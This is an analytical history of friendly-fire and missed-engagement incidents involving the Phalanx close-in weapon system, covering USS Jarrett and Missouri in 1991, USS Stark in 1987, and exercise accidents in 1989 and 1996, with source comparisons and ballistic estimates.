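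The other missile flew towards Missouri at 605 knots, or 311 m/s, about 114 m above the water. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Appendix H*, a timeline drawn from the Navy's daily situation reports, puts Missouri 12 miles off Kuwait City at the time. At 605 knots a missile covers 12 nautical miles in 71 seconds. The entry for that morning also includes "no ESM detected", referring to electronic support measures, the receivers a ship uses to detect hostile radars. The crews evidently had not detected the missile's own radar, so later in the day they could not rely on silence from those receivers to mean that the air was clear.

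Jarrett and an airborne Seahawk helicopter launched chaff, flares and other decoys, and Missouri launched its own countermeasures. Gloucester then shot the missile down with two Sea Dart missiles. The Battleship Missouri Memorial's *The Gulf War* calls this the first time an anti-air missile destroyed an enemy missile in combat at sea. The decoys may already have saved the battleship. According to the caption to a painting of the attack, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, the chaff and flares confused the missile's guidance, and it crossed close astern of Missouri before Gloucester hit it.

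The record of earlier attacks gave captains good reason to launch chaff at any hint of a missile. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, reviewed their combat use since 1967. He found that decoys, jamming and similar measures had defeated every salvo against which an alert crew used them, whereas he could confirm only one hard kill. He still put the chance of a hit on a ship that defended itself at 26 per cent, but that category includes ships that used only guns or missiles. Launching chaff on a false alarm does little harm unless another ship's gun fires on the cloud.

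According to Parken, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic during the attack, but none fired. Jarrett's gun did not fire at the missile either, because the missile was out of range.

### The burst and the damage

The official account of the burst is in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Defense Department report on depleted uranium. The investigators included the incident because some Phalanx ammunition of the period had a depleted uranium core instead of a tungsten one, although nobody confirmed which type Jarrett fired. They place Jarrett two to three miles off Missouri's port side.

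Missouri's former executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, estimated that four rounds hit a bulkhead above the "surrender deck", where Japan formally surrendered in 1945. All but one bounced off and left dents. The other went through thin metal high on the bulkhead and then through a guest berth. The executive officer recalled that the Navy never found it, and it probably fell into the sea.

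The figure of four hits is therefore one officer's recollection, which the investigators reported as an estimate. It is believable, since dents in painted steel are easy to count and a senior officer would have gone to look at them. The true number was probably at least four and may have been higher, because a spent round that struck a mast, a gun turret or the armoured side could have left a mark that nobody noticed. Parken writes that the fire "sprayed" Missouri and gives no number. He also quotes a Navy statement, released six and a half months after the war, in about September 1991, that described the damage as "superficial".

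Neither account states how many rounds the gun fired. Early versions of Phalanx fired at most 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. If Jarrett's gun was an early version and fired a preset burst of 60 or 100 rounds at that rate, it fired for 1.2 or 2 seconds, which fits the investigators' phrase "a quick burst". The four hits would then be about 7 or 4 per cent of the rounds fired.

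### How the rounds reached Missouri

Two nautical miles is 3,700 m, more than twice the gun's maximum effective range, but its rounds can fly about 5,500 m. They could therefore have reached Missouri at two miles, and three miles was about the limit of their range.

A chaff cloud is almost entirely air, so every round that Jarrett fired at it carried on past it. Suppose, for illustration, that the cloud hung halfway between the ships, 1,850 m from Jarrett and 100 m above the sea. The gun would point upwards by about three degrees, and the line of fire would be 200 m above the water at Missouri, twice as far away. Air resistance slows the rounds, so they might take six or seven seconds to get there, and gravity would pull them down by roughly 150 to 250 m in that time. The rounds could therefore come down at about the height of a battleship's upper decks without anyone having aimed at the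 ship.

Air resistance also explains why the damage was so slight. A round fired at 1,113 m/s and 45 degrees would travel 126 km in a vacuum, but in air it travels 5.5 km, losing nearly all its speed on the way. A round that had slowed to 300 m/s when it reached Missouri would have only 7 per cent of its original energy. The investigators likewise attribute the dents to rounds that had lost most of their energy. If Jarrett had been one mile away instead of two or three, the same burst would have struck much harder.

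Missouri's position behind the target was largely predictable, because a ship launches chaff to protect itself and the cloud opens close to it. If a nearby ship's gun engages the cloud as a missile, it will fire roughly towards the ship that launched the chaff. Missouri was about 270 m long and Jarrett lay off its side, so at 3,700 m the battleship filled about four degrees of the frigate's view, and any cloud between them within that arc had Missouri behind it. A real target can create the same danger. If Jarrett's gun had fired at the Silkworm as the missile crossed close astern of Missouri, the rounds that missed would have passed just as near the battleship, although a captain might accept that risk to stop a missile.

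The ships probably could not spread out to reduce the danger. Mines had damaged two American warships in the northern Gulf a week before, and Jarrett had to pass through areas that minesweepers had cleared. A cleared area gives a group of ships less room to maneuver than open sea, though accounts of the burst do not record how much room these ships had.

Even if it kept its muzzle speed, a round would need 3.3 seconds to travel the 3,700 m to Missouri. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, the last round left the barrel before the first one reached the battleship, so Missouri's crew could not have known to warn Jarrett until the firing was over.

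### Before dawn or in the afternoon

The investigators place the burst during the Silkworm attack, but Parken places it during a second alarm that afternoon. By then Gloucester had left, and the destroyer HMS Exeter and the minesweeper HMS Atherstone were with Missouri and Jarrett. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well ashore. Exeter's crew saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between it and Jarrett, and Jarrett's Phalanx locked onto the chaff and fired.

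| | GulfLINK | Parken |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the burst | During the Silkworm attack | Later in the afternoon |
| Missile in the air | Yes | No |
| British ships present | Gloucester | Exeter and Atherstone |
| Position of the chaff | Not stated | Between Missouri and Jarrett |
| Mode of Jarrett's gun | Automatic | Automatic, already set before the alarm |
| Cause | The gun "malfunctioned" | The gun locked onto chaff |
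| Hits | Four, by one officer's estimate | No number |

The investigators worked for the Defense Department and drew on an officer who had been aboard Missouri, so their account of the damage is the better one. They gave no time of day, which mattered less to them because they wanted to know who might have come into contact with depleted uranium. They also describe the ships shelling Faylaka Island, whereas the Navy summary describes Missouri's bombardment of Faylaka on the night before the ground offensive began on 24 February. The battleship may have fired on the island again, or the investigators may have combined separate events.

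Other details suggest that they did not study the naval incident closely. They name low visibility as a major factor in every friendly-fire incident they list. But one of those incidents, an air attack on a Marine convoy, happened under clear skies at noon, and a radar-directed gun without a camera does not depend on visibility.

Parken's account is much more specific but less well sourced. For the second alarm, he links to a 2019 post on the history blog wwiiafterwwii. He gives no link for the Navy statement and quotes only two words of it, which concern the damage, not the time. His main subject is a video of the crew in Missouri's plotting room, where they directed the 16-inch guns. Later in the video, sailors brace for another missile and put on gas masks, until the executive officer announces that there is "no reported missile activity". If Parken has dated this footage correctly, it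 is good evidence that a second alarm took place, but not that Jarrett's gun fired during it, because the plotting room is deep inside the ship's armour, where nobody could have seen the burst.

The Navy's own histories do not establish when the burst occurred. The Naval History and Heritage Command's account of Jarrett describes the dawn attack in detail, including the missile's height, but omits the burst. Each daily entry in the situation reports covers events up to six in the morning, so a burst at dawn would appear under 25 February and one in the afternoon under 26 February, but neither entry mentions it. The timeline is only a selection, however, and might have left out minor damage to a battleship whatever the hour.

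Jarrett more likely fired in the afternoon than during the morning attack, though not by a wide margin. There were probably two missile alarms that day, and only the first became famous. An investigator or witness who remembered chaff, a missile alarm and a burst of gunfire could easily have placed the gunfire in the famous attack by mistake. It is harder to see how someone could mistakenly describe a separate incident with different British ships, a burning oil well and a reason for the false alarm. Smoke is also a plausible cause, since the real attack that morning had begun with a report of two plumes ashore. But the blog post may rest on poor sources, and a single log entry from either ship could overturn this judgement.

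The kind of error depends on what time of day the gun fired. If it was dawn, Jarrett's crew had the gun in automatic mode because a real missile was seconds away, and the false engagement was a side effect of a defence the ships needed. The gun may even have been firing at the missile, and someone later concluded that it had fired at chaff. If it was the afternoon, there was no missile to defend against. People first mistook smoke for a launch, and the chaff released in response was the only target the gun had.

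### Malfunction or wrong target

According to GulfLINK, the gun "malfunctioned" and fired "for some reason". The second phrase suggests that the investigators did not know the cause. They may have used "malfunctioned" loosely, to mean that the gun did something nobody wanted. In the stricter sense, a malfunction means that a part broke or a program failed, so that the gun fired on a track that did not meet its engagement criteria. Alternatively, every part may have worked, and the computer may have correctly applied its criteria to a track that came from chaff. Technicians can repair a broken gun, and the other guns in the fleet are no more dangerous than before. But if a working gun fired on chaff, any other gun of the same version could do so too.

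Several physical explanations fit the accounts. All of them are inferences from the way such radars work, and none has direct evidence behind it.

- The computer joined several clouds into one fast track. This requires at least two bundles of chaff, and GulfLINK's phrase is "one or more".
- The search radar picked up a closed canister as it flew from Missouri towards Jarrett. This fits Parken's statement that the chaff fell between the ships, but a canister is in flight only briefly.
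- Strong echoes saturated the search radar's receiver, as those from an island did in the Johns Hopkins tests. Missouri may have been about as far away as that island, and a battleship seen from the side returns a very strong echo even without chaff.
- The wind carried the cloud towards Jarrett, and the crew had set the minimum speed low enough to admit it, perhaps as a defence against boats or helicopters. Neither account mentions the wind or the setting.
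- A component failed.

Interference between guns is a poor candidate, because Jarrett carried only one Phalanx and Missouri's four were miles away.

The explanation also has to account for the tracking radar, which should have found that the chaff was hardly moving. Saturation of the search radar would not by itself cause an error in the tracking radar's speed measurement, but a series of chaff clouds could, if the tracking beam wandered from one to the next. The simplest of these explanations is that the minimum target speed was set low enough for a drifting cloud to pass both radars without a malfunction, but nobody has reported that setting.

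The Block 1 version of the gun engages targets at about 3,600 m. If Jarrett was three nautical miles from Missouri, a cloud close to the battleship was well beyond that range, so the cloud must have opened or drifted a long way towards Jarrett, or the radar must have measured its distance wrongly. At two miles, neither explanation is needed. Neither account identifies the version of Jarrett's gun, which matters because Block 1 was less likely than its predecessor to mistake a slow object for a fast one.

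Missouri's four guns were also in automatic mode and did not fire at dawn, but this is weak evidence against Jarrett's gun. Missouri's chaff moved away from Missouri, so it should have failed those guns' test for an approaching object. Jarrett's own gun would be a better comparison. If the burst came in the afternoon and the gun was also in automatic mode at dawn, it did not fire on the chaff that Jarrett, the helicopter and probably Missouri launched during that first attack. Something particular to the afternoon would then have triggered the burst, such as the position of the chaff clouds, the wind or a new fault. This comparison is hypothetical because Parken does not say when Jarrett's crew switched the gun to automatic.

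The short burst is weak evidence that the gun was working. The computer may have stopped firing because the target no longer counted as a threat. But a gun set to fire 60-round bursts would also stop after 60 rounds if its radar were faulty, and an operator may have used the override.

A record of the track at the moment of firing and of the crew's speed limits would show whether the gun malfunctioned. If the track showed an object approaching at several hundred metres a second, the computer applied its criteria correctly to a false measurement. If it showed an object approaching at 20 m/s and the minimum speed was lower than that, the gun did what its settings allowed. If the minimum was higher, the gun malfunctioned in the strict sense. The results of the technicians' checks after the burst would also help. A broken part usually stays broken, so a gun that passed every test would suggest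 that the chaff caused the firing.

The Navy has published some of the records. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33) I* (2020) lists the frigate's annual command operations reports, including one for 1991. That report, or either ship's deck log, could give the time of the burst. The annual report is less likely to include the radar track, which the gun's computer may never have stored.

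Until such a record appears, it seems somewhat more likely that a working gun classified chaff as a target than that the gun was broken. The false detections that the Johns Hopkins engineers explained came from the radar's design and conditions at sea, not broken parts. A fault that appeared just as chaff came in front of the gun would be a bigger coincidence, unless only a very strong echo could trigger it.

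## USS Stark and the gun left in manual mode, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired. Three days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. By this account, a precaution against the kind of error Jarrett's gun made four years later left Stark at risk of missing a real threat.

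The Navy's formal investigation, which Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed in June 1987, supports only part of that account. Sharp found that the gun was on standby, a lower state of readiness than manual mode, and that it had an unrepaired fault. The copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) has released follows the attack almost minute by minute, but censors blacked out Sharp's opinions.

### From first detection to impact

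Iraq was at war with Iran, and its aircraft regularly attacked shipping in the Gulf. From about 8 p.m. an American radar plane tracked an Iraqi aircraft flying south and reported the aircraft's position to ships in the area. At about 8:15 Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the combat information centre, to watch it closely.

The table uses Sharp's times, but some press accounts put every event an hour later. The distances at the two launches come from Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post that draws on the book *Missile Inbound*.

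| Time (p.m.) | Distance of the aircraft | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | – | The Phalanx operator leaves his post to go to the toilet |
| 8:55 | – | Brindel asks why the aircraft is not on the ship's own radar, and a sailor corrects the radar's range setting |
| 8:58 | 70 nautical miles | The radar detects the aircraft |
| 9:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to send a warning by radio, and Moncrief tells him to wait |
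| 9:05 | 32.5 | The aircraft turns towards Stark, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 9:07 | 22.5 | The aircraft fires its first missile. A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew takes for a ship. Moncrief notices the turn |
| 9:08 | 15.5 | The aircraft fires its second missile. Stark sends two radio warnings, and a sailor goes to arm the chaff launchers |
| 9:09 | About 10 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach Moncrief. Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

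The first missile was in the air for about two and a half minutes. The Los Angeles Times gave the Exocet's speed as 600 mph (268 m/s), at which 22.5 nautical miles takes 155 seconds. The sailor who armed the chaff launchers needed only about 45 seconds, so a crew that had recognised the first launch could have had chaff in the air before the missile arrived. The Pentagon at first put the launch at 11 or 12 miles, which would have left the crew about half as long. On that basis, an official told the Los Angeles Times that there had been no time for chaff or jamming to help (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*).

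Nobody recognised it, partly because nobody expected an attack. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. In February, staff officers had told Stark's officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Moncrief still assumed the aircraft would fly past.

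Earlier false alarms may have made matters worse. Stark had a receiver that could sound an alarm when it detected a missile's radar, but its operator had switched the sound off because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. The receiver picked up a radar locking on to the ship about a minute before the first hit, according to a separate inquiry reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The crew attributed the signal to the aircraft. Navy Matters argues it probably came from the first missile, and that a crew who understood this would have had time to switch the gun to automatic.

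### The case for manual mode

The rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly, and Brindel could fire only on aircraft that showed hostile intent. The gun's engagement criteria don't test whether an aircraft is friendly or has shown hostile intent, so he wanted a person to decide whether to fire.

An industry source quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought the precaution unnecessary because the crew could set the gun to look only for "something moving at the speed of a rocket". The engagement criteria do include a minimum speed, so this is a good objection for helicopters and slow aircraft, but it is weaker for jets. After its turn, the Iraqi aircraft covered 17 nautical miles in about three minutes, or roughly 175 m/s. If the gun's limits allowed it, a minimum speed of 220 m/s would have excluded that aircraft and still let the gun engage the Exocets. But a fighter can fly as fast as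 an Exocet, and a minimum that high would also exclude slower missiles.

Navy Matters objects that a gun with a range of about 1,500 yards could not have hit an aircraft 15 or 20 miles away. That is true of the aircraft that attacked Stark, which the crew had expected to pass no closer than four nautical miles from the ship. But Brindel was describing his normal practice, and the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis states that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. The gun could have hit one that came low overhead.

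The blog instead proposes keeping the gun in automatic throughout a war zone and switching to manual only when a friendly aircraft has permission to approach, even if this occasionally kills a friendly pilot. At 175 m/s, an aircraft takes 74 seconds to cover seven nautical miles, so an attentive crew would have time to make the switch. But Stark's crew did not notice for two minutes that an aircraft had turned towards them, and with the gun in automatic, the same inattention could have killed a friendly pilot.

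### The gun's actual setting

Brindel told reporters that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. Sharp found that the gun stayed on standby throughout the attack, and that neither Moncrief nor the senior fire-control technician had even switched it to manual. Brindel also said he was in the ship's command centre during the raid, but he had gone to his cabin at 8:57 and reached the combat information centre only after the first hit, so he could not have seen what the watch did with the gun before then.

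Standby protected friendly aircraft little more than manual mode would have, and it deprived the crew of the gun's recommendation to fire. His wish to spare friendly aircraft can explain why the gun was not in automatic, but it is a poor explanation for leaving it on standby while an aircraft that could fire Exocets approached.

Whether the gun gave any warning is less certain. Officials who assumed it was in manual mode told the Los Angeles Times that its radar should still have sounded an alarm, and they suspected a partial malfunction because Brindel had reported none. Sharp's released findings mention no alarm from the gun, which the standby setting may fully explain. However, the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis states that Phalanx searched for targets even on standby and that there was no sign it had detected the missiles. If so, something other than the standby setting kept it from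 detecting them.

### A blocked view and an unrepaired fault

The ship itself may have blocked the gun. On frigates of Stark's class, the Phalanx stands near the stern on the roof of the helicopter hangar, and the superstructure obstructs its view ahead. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis places this bearing near the limit of the gun's arc of fire and suggests that the missiles may have flown in along the edge of its blind zone. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* implies that the gun could not have fired at all unless the ship turned. Sharp's released findings do not settle which account is right, but he found that Stark held the same course from the first radar contact until the second missile hit.

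If the ship had turned 60 degrees to the right, the missiles would have been directly off its port side, in clear view of the gun. At one degree a second, a rate assumed here for illustration, the turn would have taken a minute. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's turn and the first hit.

The gun was also in doubtful condition. It had sometimes failed a routine operating test, and it still had the fault when Stark left port on the morning of the attack. Investigators later traced the fault to a misconnected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. Brindel knew about the test failures but did not report them to the Navy, because an officer had told him the gun would work in the "Battle Short" setting and because a part the crew believed was defective was on order. The crew had not fired the gun for calibration or training since 22 March, eight weeks earlier,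 and the calibration was overdue. They wrongly believed they could calibrate it only in an approved gunnery area.

Some early press reports were therefore closer to the truth than the official statements. Unnamed technicians had claimed that Stark sailed while its Phalanx needed a part that was unavailable. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (*Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*) that he had no evidence for this, and that the ship's readiness report on the day of the attack mentioned no problem with the gun. But Brindel had not reported the fault, so the readiness report was weak evidence that the gun was working.

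None of this shows that the gun would have failed. The fault was intermittent, and one of the officials who suspected a malfunction still insisted that the gun would have worked if the crew had switched it to automatic. But he spoke within a week of the attack, before Sharp had heard the evidence. Sharp later concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That system also included chaff, a 76 mm gun and longer-ranged missiles, so his conclusion does not show that Phalanx alone could have saved the ship.

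In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel later admitted failings in the watch but argued that the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. Sharp's board blamed Brindel's leadership and recommended courts-martial for him and Moncrief. The Navy reprimanded both men instead, and both left the service. The two explanations are partly compatible, since the captain was also responsible for maintaining the gun and reporting its faults.

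### USS Chandler and USS Reuben James, 1988

On 12 February 1988 the destroyer USS Chandler and the frigate USS Reuben James were escorting four merchant ships through the Gulf when an Iraqi bomber came up behind them on a typical attack run. Chandler's captain, Steve Smith, told the Los Angeles Times (*Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*) that he sent his crew to battle stations, warned the pilot by radio and, when the bomber kept coming, fired two flares. The bomber turned away and seconds later launched two missiles, one of which turned unexpectedly and passed within eight miles of the convoy.

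Smith said Phalanx was set to fire automatically if the missile approached. He kept the decision to fire his longer-ranged Standard missiles for himself, and he came within about a minute of firing one. The squadron's commodore, who was aboard, judged afterwards that the two ships would have been right to fire but were not wrong to hold back.

This division makes sense because the weapons have different ranges. Smith could watch the missile before deciding whether to use a Standard, and if he waited too long, the gun could still fire without an order. An automatic gun at close range may make it easier for a captain to hold fire at long range, although Smith did not give this as his reason for waiting.

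The encounter did not test whether automatic mode was safe, because at eight miles the bomber was roughly nine times farther away than the gun's maximum effective range. The danger Brindel had described was also present, because Smith had feared the bomber would fly right over the ships. If it had done so at low altitude with the gun in automatic, its safety would have depended on the engagement criteria and on an operator using the override in time.

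Smith did have more latitude than Brindel. After the attack on Stark, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, American commanders in the Gulf were freer to interpret hostile intent and did not have to wait to be fired on. But the earlier rules already gave a captain the right and the responsibility to protect his ship. Under those rules, three days before the attack on Stark, an Iraqi Mirage fighter approached the destroyer USS Coontz. At 39 miles, the crew radioed the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, loaded a Standard missile on its launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards them, and they did not fire.

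### How much of the loss came from avoiding a false engagement

Stark lost 37 sailors, and the Navy first estimated the repair bill at $142 million. Keeping the gun out of automatic mode explains that loss only if automatic mode would have saved the ship. One gun would have had time to engage the missiles in turn, because at 268 m/s each spent about 13 seconds in the last 3,600 metres, and they arrived 20 to 30 seconds apart. But the gun would also have needed a clear view and accurate aim. There is reason to doubt that it had either, because the missiles were so near the edge of its arc, its elevation circuit had a fault, and it had not been calibrated for eight weeks.

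Manual mode would have been even less likely to save the ship. Based on the ranges published for the later Block 1 gun, an operator would have had about six seconds to act on a recommendation to fire, and Stark's operator had been away from his post for 19 minutes. Another technician could have pressed the button, but only if he had noticed the recommendation while nobody in the room knew a missile was coming.

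Most of the measures the crew neglected carried no risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. They could have sent the radio warning at 43 miles, turned the ship, armed the chaff launchers and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. Stark is therefore weak evidence that a navy has to accept more false engagements to stop more missiles. It is stronger evidence that manual mode depends on someone recognising the attack in time to fire the gun or change its setting. For four minutes after the aircraft turned towards Stark, nobody aboard recognised the attack.

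## Two exercise accidents: USS Iwo Jima, 1989, and a US Navy A-6, 1996

Phalanx guns also hit friendly forces in two peacetime exercises. In October 1989, USS El Paso fired at a falling drone and killed an officer aboard USS Iwo Jima. In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US Navy A-6 that was towing a practice target for it. Unlike Stark's crew, both crews expected a target and had planned to fire. The guns probably measured their targets correctly, since a falling drone and a low-flying jet both approach a ship fast.

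### El Paso's gun and the falling drone

At about 4:30 p.m. on 11 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship El Paso and the amphibious assault ship Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The Navy said at the time that objects from El Paso's Phalanx struck two people aboard Iwo Jima. Iwo Jima's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, died, and the other sailor survived.

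The usual explanation comes from the Phalanx article on Fandom, a site where volunteers write encyclopedia articles. According to the article, the gun hit a target drone, then engaged it again as it fell because the drone still counted as a threat to El Paso, and rounds struck Iwo Jima's bridge. The article gives the date as 13 October, two days after the accident. The Navy's statement confirms the gun, the ships and the casualties, but not the second engagement. The Navy called the objects that hit Iwo Jima unidentified and left open whether they were projectiles or shrapnel. They could have been rounds from the first burst that missed the drone, or rounds that skipped off the water.

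A second engagement is still plausible, because a destroyed target can pass the engagement criteria. A radar measures where a drone is and how fast it is moving, but not whether its engine has stopped or its guidance has failed. If the gun disabled a drone flying towards the ship at 200 m/s, 1,500 m away and 100 m above the sea, and the drone kept its forward speed, it would fall for about four and a half seconds and come 900 m closer before hitting the water. It would be approaching throughout the fall, probably still within the speed limits. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun could fire more than 200 further rounds at it.

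A real drone would lose some speed and might break into several pieces. The computer could treat such changes as signs of a kill, but they take time to measure and can be misleading. Some anti-ship missiles dive at the end of their flight, for instance, so a target that loses height has not necessarily been destroyed.

Wreckage can also be dangerous. In an exercise on 10 February 1983, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim hit a drone at close range. According to Fandom, debris bounced off the sea into the ship, the drone's remaining fuel started a fire aboard, and a civilian instructor died.

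El Paso's second burst may therefore have had some defensive value, but small rounds can do little to stop heavy wreckage. Continued fire is more useful against a target that is damaged but still flying, which the computer may not be able to distinguish from a falling wreck. Mistaking a destroyed target for a live one wastes rounds and endangers anyone behind the target, while mistaking a live missile for a destroyed one may let it hit the ship. In combat the second error is usually worse, so it makes sense to keep firing when in doubt. In an exercise with an unarmed drone and other ships nearby, it makes more sense to stop.

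As the target falls, the gun also aims lower, towards those ships. In the example above, rounds fired at the drone when it is 100 m up would pass roughly 120 m above the water at a distance of 2,000 m from the gun. Four seconds later, the drone is about 20 m up and 700 m away, and rounds that miss it would be only about 35 m up at 2,000 m, not far above the bridge of a large ship. These estimates allow for gravity but not for the height of the gun above the water. The second burst could therefore endanger a ship that the first had passed safely over. The accounts do not give the distance between El Paso and Iwo Jima, so this explanation is only a possibility.

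A friendly ship lay within reach of rounds that passed the target, as when Jarrett fired on Missouri's chaff. But chaff hardly moves, whereas a falling drone really is approaching fast, so a more accurate speed measurement would not have prevented the second burst. The crew could have prevented it by using the override as soon as the drone began to fall, although they would have had only a few seconds. It would have been safer to keep Iwo Jima out of the line of fire, which extends the full 5,500 m that the rounds can travel, throughout the drone's flight and fall.

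Neither the Navy's statement nor Fandom mentions a change in procedure after the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Collision at Sea Adds to List of Navy's Mishaps* (1989) reports that 102 Navy personnel had died in training and routine operations that year by mid-November 1989, the highest toll of the decade.

### Yūgiri shoots down the aircraft towing its target

On 3 June 1996, Hawaii time, an A-6E Intruder attack aircraft from the carrier USS Independence was towing a target for Yūgiri about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. Both were taking part in RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft approached from the ship's left at 340 knots (175 m/s) and 700 feet (about 210 m). Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a user-written entry, describes the target as 2 m long and 18 cm in diameter. It was made of radar-reflective material so that the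 gun could lock on more easily.

The exercise tested how quickly the ship's crew could respond to an air threat. According to TWZ, the crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find the target and fire on it with live ammunition. Instead, Yūgiri's Phalanx hit the jet in the middle of the fuselage. The engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed and the aircraft began to spin. Both aviators ejected before it crashed on the other side of the ship, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the bombardier-navigator had only scrapes.

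Japanese officials first suspected a fault in the gun. The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane* reported that Tensuke Kobayashi, a Japanese navy official, said mechanical trouble might have caused the accident and the rounds had apparently been "launched when they weren't meant to be". The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) reported that Japanese defence officials also said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the aircraft.

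An unintended shot was plausible. In May 1994 a Phalanx aboard USS Lake Erie fired two rounds while the ship was berthed in Pearl Harbor. But human error contributed to that accident too. According to Fandom, sailors were testing the firing circuit, and investigators found that the crew had missed rounds left in the ammunition drive because it had not properly carried out the required inspections.

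Japan's Defense Agency blamed two officers in its findings on Yūgiri, published on 23 October 1996. The gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the American aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to notice the mistake. The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996) reports these findings. Fandom adds that the aircraft was still inside the gun's engagement envelope, the region where the gun can engage a target.

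The press reports are unclear about whether the gun was in manual or automatic mode. In either mode, a person chose when to fire and fired too early.

The captain probably had little time to reverse the order. According to the Virginian-Pilot's first report, the gun could react as quickly as two seconds after detection, and the jet would have flown 350 m in that time. He had a better chance of catching the mistake beforehand, by asking whether the aircraft had reported its position.

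### Why speed and heading do not separate a jet from its target

A towed target follows the aircraft at the same speed on nearly the same course, so any minimum or maximum speed that excludes the jet also excludes the target. Both also pass the test for an approaching object. The jet arrives first and would normally return a much stronger echo than an object 18 cm across, even one made to reflect radar. If the gun ranks threats by how soon they will arrive, it ranks the jet above the target.

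An IFF query could have distinguished the A-6 from the target it was towing, but Phalanx does not use IFF, according to Fandom, so the crew had to rely on distance and timing. How much time they had depends on the length of the tow cable, and the sources disagree on that length.

| Source of the figure | Distance from jet to target | Delay at 175 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Toshinori Yanagiya, the Japanese official in charge of military training | 100 yards (91 m) | 0.5 s |
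| The Virginian-Pilot | At least 2 miles (3.2 km) | At least 18 s |
| US officials, according to TWZ | 2.5 miles (4.0 km) | 23 s |
| Aviation Safety Network | 5.5 to 6 km | 31 to 34 s |

Yanagiya's figure of 100 yards is hard to believe. At that distance from the target, the jet would have been almost in the line of fire during the approach, and even a well-aimed burst could have hit it. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996), which reported his figure, noted that aircraft typically tow such targets up to three miles behind them. The US Navy supplied the aircraft and was more likely to know the cable's length. If Yanagiya was right, whoever planned the exercise deserves much of the blame that fell on the gunnery officer.

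With a 2.5-mile cable, the safe procedure is to let the jet pass the ship before firing. When the jet passes, the target is still about 4,000 m away. The jet is then moving away, so it fails the gun's test for an approaching object, while the target still meets it. The target comes within the gun's maximum effective range about 14 seconds later and reaches the ship about nine seconds after that. An officer who waited would have had about 14 seconds to confirm the jet's position and still have had time to hit the target.

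This may be what the Japanese officials meant when they said the gun could not shoot down the aircraft. The gun's ordinary criteria would have kept it from firing on the jet once the jet had passed, but not before. The aircraft came in from the left and fell on the right, as it would if the gun had hit it during its approach, so the crash site is consistent with an early order to fire.

Fandom also mentions the possibility that the gun locked onto the target correctly and its radar then followed the tow cable up to the aircraft. This is more plausible if the aircraft was far away. At 5 km from the ship, the jet would have appeared only about one degree above a target 4 km behind it at the same height. But the radar would also have had to jump several kilometres in range or follow the thin cable's faint echo all the way, so the gun more likely locked onto the jet from the start. In either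 case, the aircraft would have been in much less danger if the officer had waited for it to pass.

The crew could have located the jet without radar. The sky was clear and visibility was about 20 km, a distance the aircraft would have taken almost two minutes to cover. A lookout could have reported when it had passed the ship, and the crew could have radioed the pilot to ask. Because the exercise was meant to test how quickly they responded, they may have felt pressure to fire early, but if they had waited, they would have lost at most one practice run.

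The A-6 was a fast, low aircraft heading for the ship, which is the kind of object Phalanx is designed to shoot down. The radar made no error, as it would have if it had mistaken chaff for a target. What mattered was that the aircraft was friendly, and Yūgiri's crew already knew this because they had arranged for it to come. Jarrett's crew could also have known that Missouri had launched chaff, but they had much less opportunity to act on it because they could not have known in advance when a cloud would appear or whether their gun would engage it.

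### What changed after the A-6 accident

Japan stopped its live-fire practice immediately, and American and Japanese officials suspended live firing by the ships in the exercise until the investigation ended, though RIMPAC continued. In October the Defense Agency said it would soon discipline both officers but had not yet decided how. The press reports do not describe any new check that a crew must complete before firing on a towed target.

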